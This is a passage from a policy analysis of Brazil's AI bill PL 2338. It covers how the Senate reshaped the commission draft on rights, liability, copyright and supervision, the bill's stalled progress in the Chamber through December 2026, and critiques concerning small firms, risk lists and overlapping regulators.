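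Zanatta and Rielli (2024) analysed that text in detail in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, written for Data Privacy Brasil, which supported the bill and whose co-director, Bruno Bioni, had been a member of the commission. They emphasise how much survived. They are right about the bill's general structure, but particular provisions changed more than their emphasis suggests.

Everyone affected by an AI system keeps the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. The rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review now belong only to people affected by high-risk systems, whereas the commission draft granted them regardless of risk class. Regulators will set the deadline for an explanation, which the commission draft had fixed at fifteen days. Trade secrets now expressly limit the right to an explanation, a question the commission draft had left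 open. Human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the art.

Because of this change, the high-risk list determines who has these rights as well as which companies have extra duties. The list no longer has a separate entry for credit scoring, although Mendes had used credit scoring at the hearing as an example of a riskier system. A rejected borrower would have to argue that a personal loan is an "essential" private service, or rely on article 20 of the LGPD.

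Regulators may add uses to the list. Mendes had defended the commission's choice of an exhaustive list because it gave certainty. Gomes argued that the list should be open, because a company with a risky but unlisted use would otherwise have an unfair advantage over its competitors. The practical difference is fairly small, since the commission draft also let the authority add uses, but Gomes strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons for additions.

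Suppliers no longer have to classify every system before they release it. According to DataGuidance (2024), the preliminary assessment is compulsory only for generative and general-purpose AI and is otherwise optional good practice. High-risk systems still need an algorithmic impact assessment before they reach the market, and its conclusions are still public, apart from trade secrets. Companies may choose their own method, within a required minimum. The commission draft required them to send every full assessment to an authority, but later regulation will now set when they must do so.

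The Senate added three types of system to the commission's list of prohibited AI: autonomous weapons, systems meant to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material, and systems that use personality traits or past behaviour to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The commission's draft had classified the last type only as high-risk. However, the Senate's high-risk list still includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict violations by profiling individuals, so regulators or courts will have to decide where one provision ends and the other begins.

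The Senate text also moved live facial recognition to the prohibited list, but it is less strict than that suggests. Under the commission draft, police could not use the technology until Congress passed a specific law. The Senate text includes exceptions that would let police use it without a further law. These cover criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, searches for victims and missing people, grave threats to life, crimes in progress, and the recapture of fugitives and execution of arrest warrants. The exception for fugitives and warrants may permit much of what critics wanted to stop, because comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people is one of the technology's main uses. Data Privacy Brasil opposed the provision throughout 2024.

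The bill no longer includes the commission's two tiers of liability. Article 35, which the Federal Senate reproduces in a comparison with proposed changes to the Civil Code, leaves harm to consumers under the consumer code. In other cases, the Civil Code and special laws apply, and courts must consider a system's autonomy and risk when deciding which liability rule applies. A judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works would make proof excessively difficult.

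Consumers therefore lose little, but job applicants lose more, because the commission draft guaranteed strict liability for high-risk hiring systems and the Senate text leaves the question to a judge. The consumer group Idec (2024) had asked in May for the opposite change, strict and joint liability for all AI systems, because companies know much more about those systems than the people they harm. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor, criticises the Senate for not creating a liability regime of its own.

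The commission finished its draft just as ChatGPT appeared, and the draft had no separate rules for generative AI. Mendes and Kira had asked for such rules in their article. The Senate text defines general-purpose and generative AI and imposes extra duties on developers whose systems pose a systemic risk, meaning potentially significant harm to individual and social rights. These developers must, for example, write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand. Synthetic images, audio, video and text must carry an identifier that lets people check their origin, as far as the technology allows. The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes ordinary general-purpose models from those with systemic risk.

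On copyright, the Senate reversed the commission's approach. The commission draft had allowed research bodies, news organisations and some other users to mine protected works without permission. The Senate text requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, lets rights holders forbid the use of their works, and entitles them to payment. Only rights holders who live in Brazil can claim this payment, and the amount must take account of the AI company's size and the effects on competition. Research organisations, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions keep an exception if they have lawful access, use no more than they need and have no commercial purpose.

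This goes further than EU law, which lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining but creates no general right to payment. The singer Marisa Monte, in *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro*, asked what other business gets its inputs for free. Senator Marcos Rogério said he agreed with artists on the substance but wanted the rules in the copyright law, because two special laws on the same subject could conflict. Gomes rejected the amendment to remove the rules from the bill.

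The commission had left the federal executive to choose the central supervisory authority. The Senate text names the ANPD as coordinator of a new national system, the SIA, which also includes the sector regulators. The central bank, for example, would supervise banks' use of AI, and the ANPD would regulate directly only where no sector regulator exists. A cooperation council would produce guidelines, and a committee of scientists would advise. This still resembles the hybrid that Mendes described in October 2023, but it gives the sector regulators a larger role. By July 2024 the Senate had dropped the idea of a single enforcement authority, which many businesses had opposed.

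### The bargain of 5 December 2024

The committee's last negotiations concerned workers, online platforms and copyright. Before the vote, the news site Brasil de Fato reported that the national industry confederation (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the bill.

CNI got much of what it wanted on 28 November. According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes removed rules on mass layoffs and workers' right to take part in impact assessments at CNI's request. The remaining provisions on workers mostly instructed the authorities to develop guidelines on matters such as training and the risk of job losses. Marcos Rogério wanted to remove these too, as excessive bureaucracy, but Gomes kept them. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil supported the text but called the changes a step backwards for workers, whom the constitution promises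 to protect from automation.

Platforms were the harder issue, because the opposition saw rules on misinformation as a route to censorship. The government and the opposition reached a deal that let the committee approve the bill on 5 December without a recorded vote. The transcript, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), lists what Gomes gave up:

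- internet platforms' AI systems came off the high-risk list;
- regulators could no longer cite risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism as grounds for adding a high-risk use;
- article 31, which would have made developers of generative AI look for and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial release, disappeared;
- a new article 77 left the regulation of online content, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend it, to a separate law.

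The bill kept information integrity as one of its general foundations and in the provision on reporting serious incidents. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said the principle was unharmed. Marcos Rogério, who had warned that vague words such as "reliable" would let officials run a "ministry of truth", was also content. André Fernandes, of the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Agência Brasil that the deal diluted the text but might have little effect because information integrity remained a foundation of the bill.

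That seems too hopeful. A general foundation can help a judge interpret a rule, but the deal removed most of the rules this one could have helped interpret. Article 31 also covered much more than misinformation, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment, and the free speech objection was no reason to drop those. Mendes and Kira had described the use of AI on social media as a critical topic for Brazil. The country had no general platform law like the EU's Digital Services Act, and its own platform bill had stalled. Article 77 leaves the question to that kind of legislation.

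On 5 December Gomes thanked supporters including the bank federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the broadcasters and the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He said CNI had indicated that it broadly agreed with the text. The coalition's support was qualified. After the plenary vote, Paula Guedes of the coalition said that the text guaranteed the minimum for safe use of AI and that the Chamber should add to it, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

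The plenary passed the bill on 10 December, again without a recorded vote. Four senators, Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta, declared their opposition. Senators had filed 45 further amendments. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The governing Workers' Party and the largest opposition party had each requested a separate vote on an amendment, but both requests were withdrawn, so the deal held.

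The Senate also shelved the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020. If the Senate had amended that bill instead, the Chamber would have had the final say on the amendments. Because PL 2338 started in the Senate, any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate.

### Mendes on the Senate text

On 5 December Gomes thanked Mendes by name, along with his advisers and government staff. Mendes gave her own assessment in July 2025, in a newspaper article with Bioni and Virgilio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy. *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, 2025) praised the Senate text as a genuinely Brazilian model that had gone through a "metamorphosis" in four successive versions, and argued that criticism of the EU AI Act therefore did not automatically apply to the bill. Europe had chosen a long, prescriptive law with centralised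 supervision, while Brazil relied on existing regulators and mostly regulated particular uses of AI after the fact.

The point about existing regulators is sound, though it understates the role of national authorities in Europe. The claim about regulating after the fact is harder to accept, because a company must still assess the impact of a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and the bill prohibits some uses outright.

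Bioni and colleagues also wrote in the article that both rights and duties should grow stronger as risk increases. Their example was an automatic irrigation system, which would need neither an explanation nor an impact assessment. Credit scoring would have been a harder example, since irrigation systems rarely make decisions about people. In 2022 Mendes had stressed that the rights in the commission draft applied whatever a system's risk class. The article does not discuss what people lost when the Senate changed this, or the end of the liability tiers.

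The three wanted the Chamber to make changes, mostly about economic policy. They asked for shared data spaces for training AI, a stronger role for the competition authority, money for digital literacy and for licensing protected works, support for open systems, and a compulsory periodic review of Brazil's national AI plan.

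## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

The Senate text reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. On 4 April Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered the creation of a special committee with 34 full members to examine it, as Congresso em Foco (2025) reported. This was the quicker route because a special committee does the work of several standing committees at once.

The committee started on 20 May and elected Luisa Canziani as chair. She had written the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020, which left bans and risk lists to later laws or to industry, whereas the bill before her committee was built around them. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas, was responsible for the text. According to Brownpipe, a company blog, the committee had ten plenary sessions to deliver its opinion.

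The Chamber's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) scheduled public hearings from June to September, followed by a report, a debate and a vote. The hearings kept to the timetable, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve by 30 September, but the plan stalled at the report. *Informação Técnica*, by the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, summarises a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November at which the committee was still collecting opinions.

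### Why Motta put off the vote

In early June 2026 Motta still hoped for a committee vote by 9 June and a plenary vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he told reporters that the Chamber would not vote that week. His reasons, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026), were that Ribeiro had not finished the report, the voting agenda was blocked (which happens when Congress misses its deadline for an urgent measure), and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate.

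The first two problems were temporary, but the third was more lasting because the Senate has the final say on the Chamber's changes. Senators can accept or reject those changes but cannot write new ones. If the Chamber rewrote the copyright chapter without an agreement, the Senate could restore its own version. Motta therefore had good reason to negotiate first, though party leaders may now privately settle issues that were debated in twelve public hearings.

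By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. The LGPD and the consumer code still apply to AI systems, so Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) exaggerated when it described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum. The article itself mentioned strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign. Mendes had ended her 2023 statement to the Senate with a warning about AI in elections, which the court was now regulating.

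### The position in early December 2026

On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 3 December Ribeiro was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a panel on the legal aspects of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). By then there was no sign of a finished report or of a vote in the committee or the plenary.

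It is therefore too early to say how Ribeiro would change the risk classes, individual rights, copyright or supervision. His public statements give only a few hints. In June he asked Congress to prioritise a bill with incentives for data centres but ruled out putting those incentives in the AI bill (Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). That keeps an expensive fiscal question out of negotiations that already cover many issues.

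The Chamber faces pressure from the Senate over copyright. At a Senate debate in August, experts and government representatives said that the law should protect journalism and copyright without preventing innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). The dispute is over whether AI developers must pay for the works they use, as the Senate text requires, rather than over that general aim.

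Supervision now also depends on a second bill, which the federal executive has proposed to create the SIA, the system of regulators described in the Senate text. Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties, and a senator proposed PL 2338. The president's signature would not cure that defect. If Congress passed PL 2338 alone, its rights and duties would take effect, but the ANPD would have a weak legal basis for enforcing them, and a company could challenge its new powers in court.

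### What must happen for the bill to become law

The committee normally votes on the rapporteur's text before the plenary does, but deputies can approve an urgency request and take a bill straight to the floor. In the plenary a simple majority is enough, provided that more than half of the deputies are present. The next step depends on what they approve:

- If the Chamber passes the Senate text unchanged, it goes to the president.
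- If the Chamber amends the text, it returns to the Senate, which decides on the changes and then sends the bill to the president.
- If the Chamber rejects the bill, Congress shelves it.

The president has fifteen working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it. Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house.

Congress's ordinary session ends on 22 December, and the legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from the shelving that can follow the end of a legislature, so PL 2338 would survive without being reintroduced. The special committee would end with the legislature, as all temporary committees do. The Chamber's next president would have to create a new committee or take the bill to the plenary, and could choose another rapporteur, who would not have to use Ribeiro's work. The main danger for the bill's supporters in early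 2027 is another long delay.

### Narrower bills on the same rights

While the main bill was pending, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved smaller bills that address some of the same issues. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), a consumer bill from June 2026 requires transparency and audits against algorithmic discrimination, and gives consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and to the deletion of data.

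This could matter more to a rejected borrower than PL 2338, because neither the Senate text nor article 20 of the LGPD clearly guarantees that a person will review the refusal. It would not help a job applicant.

The second bill, PL 6706/25, would amend Brazil's internet law so that data-protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems (Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). This seems largely redundant for personal data, because the LGPD already applies regardless of the technology a company uses.

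### The cost for small firms

Business critics object that a small company cannot spread the cost of compliance as a large one can. For example, a firm with twelve employees that sells software for ranking job applicants must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it sells anything, because hiring is a high-risk use. If the assessment costs 100,000 reais, it takes 5 percent of annual revenue from a firm that earns 2 million reais and 0.1 percent from one that earns 100 million. The small firm may drop the product, leaving the market to the large foreign companies that already dominate it.

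This argument is sound, but it applies to far fewer firms than critics of the bill tend to suggest. If the same twelve people sold a program that forecasts warehouse stock, they would not normally have to carry out an impact assessment. The Senate has already eased the rules on assessments. A supplier's small size also does not limit the harm, since twelve people can sell software that screens a hundred thousand applicants.

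Mendes came closest to replying in her July 2025 newspaper article with Bioni and Almeida, where they argued that duties should increase with risk. Their irrigation example addresses the warehouse firm's case but not the hiring firm's. They also requested shared data spaces and support for open systems, which could make it cheaper for a small company to build an AI system but would not reduce the cost of assessing it.

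Another option is to set lighter rules for small companies, as the ANPD did under the LGPD in 2022. It gave small organisations more time to meet some deadlines and excused them from appointing a data protection officer, but withheld most of this relief from those whose processing is high-risk. A similar rule for AI would give little help to the hiring firm, which is the kind of company the objection is about. Public money for assessments, or free templates and testing tools from regulators, would help it more without weakening the protection of applicants.

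### Rules fixed too early

The bill's history partly supports the objection that Congress is setting rules for a technology that is still changing quickly. If Congress had passed the commission draft at once, it would have had to add rules on generative AI almost immediately. The Senate's provisions on general-purpose systems date from 2024 and may already need revision.

Mendes's best reply here is that the bill mostly regulates particular uses of AI, as the July 2025 article points out. Employers were discriminating long before anyone used a language model to read job applications, and a rule about hiring remains relevant when the software changes. The rules on general-purpose AI are more vulnerable to the objection because they depend on what a system is rather than how people use it.

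Ribeiro's answer is a "living law". He defended the idea in June 2026 at the Lisbon Forum, an annual conference co-organised by IDP, where Mendes teaches (PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026)). A law can stay current if it sets general duties and lets regulators update the details, and the Senate text already largely does this.

But companies also want to know the rules in advance. An article in the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued in May that the bill promises predictability but could produce the opposite. Any text that satisfies critics who want a flexible law will tend to disappoint those who want a predictable one. A reasonable compromise would be to review the high-risk list at fixed intervals, as Mendes and her co-authors wanted for the national AI plan.

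### Broad risk categories

The high-risk list raises the same conflict. It covers whole areas of activity, such as hiring and education, and regulators may add to it. A company cannot be certain that a product that looks harmless today will stay off the list. Investors may allow for that risk even if regulators never add anything.

Mendes shared this concern in 2022, when she defended an exhaustive list. Her 2025 argument that duties should follow risk is right in principle, but it does not settle where high risk begins. Irrigation is an easy case, but a program that transcribes job interviews for a recruiter is harder to classify, because a candidate may lose the job over a bad transcript even though the program ranks nobody.

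The regulators' duty to justify each addition is a weaker safeguard than a closed list. But with a closed list, Congress would have to add any dangerous new use itself, and it would probably be slow to do so, since it has already spent more than three years on this bill. The Chamber could give companies more certainty by requiring a transition period before a new entry takes effect.

### Overlapping regulators

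If a bank uses the applicant-ranking software, the central bank would supervise the bank's use of AI, while the ANPD enforces the LGPD over the applicants' data and coordinates the SIA. Labour authorities may also investigate if the software discriminates. Each body could ask for different documents about the same system or reach a different conclusion about it. Unlike the bank, the twelve-person supplier probably has no legal department to deal with this.

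Mendes made much the same point in 2022 when she argued for a central authority, but in July 2025 she and her co-authors presented the reliance on existing regulators as a strength. The two positions are compatible if the coordinator can settle disagreements. Existing regulators know their sectors. The central bank, for example, understands lending better than the ANPD does, and banks already answer to both.

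But coordination may be hard. The central bank is much older and larger than the ANPD, and a 2021 law protects its autonomy. Critics are right to ask who decides when the two disagree. Merging them would be impractical, so it would be more useful to require every regulator to accept a single impact assessment and to have one body lead each investigation. Ribeiro could add both rules without altering the rest of the system, although the provisions on federal bodies might have to go in the executive's companion bill.
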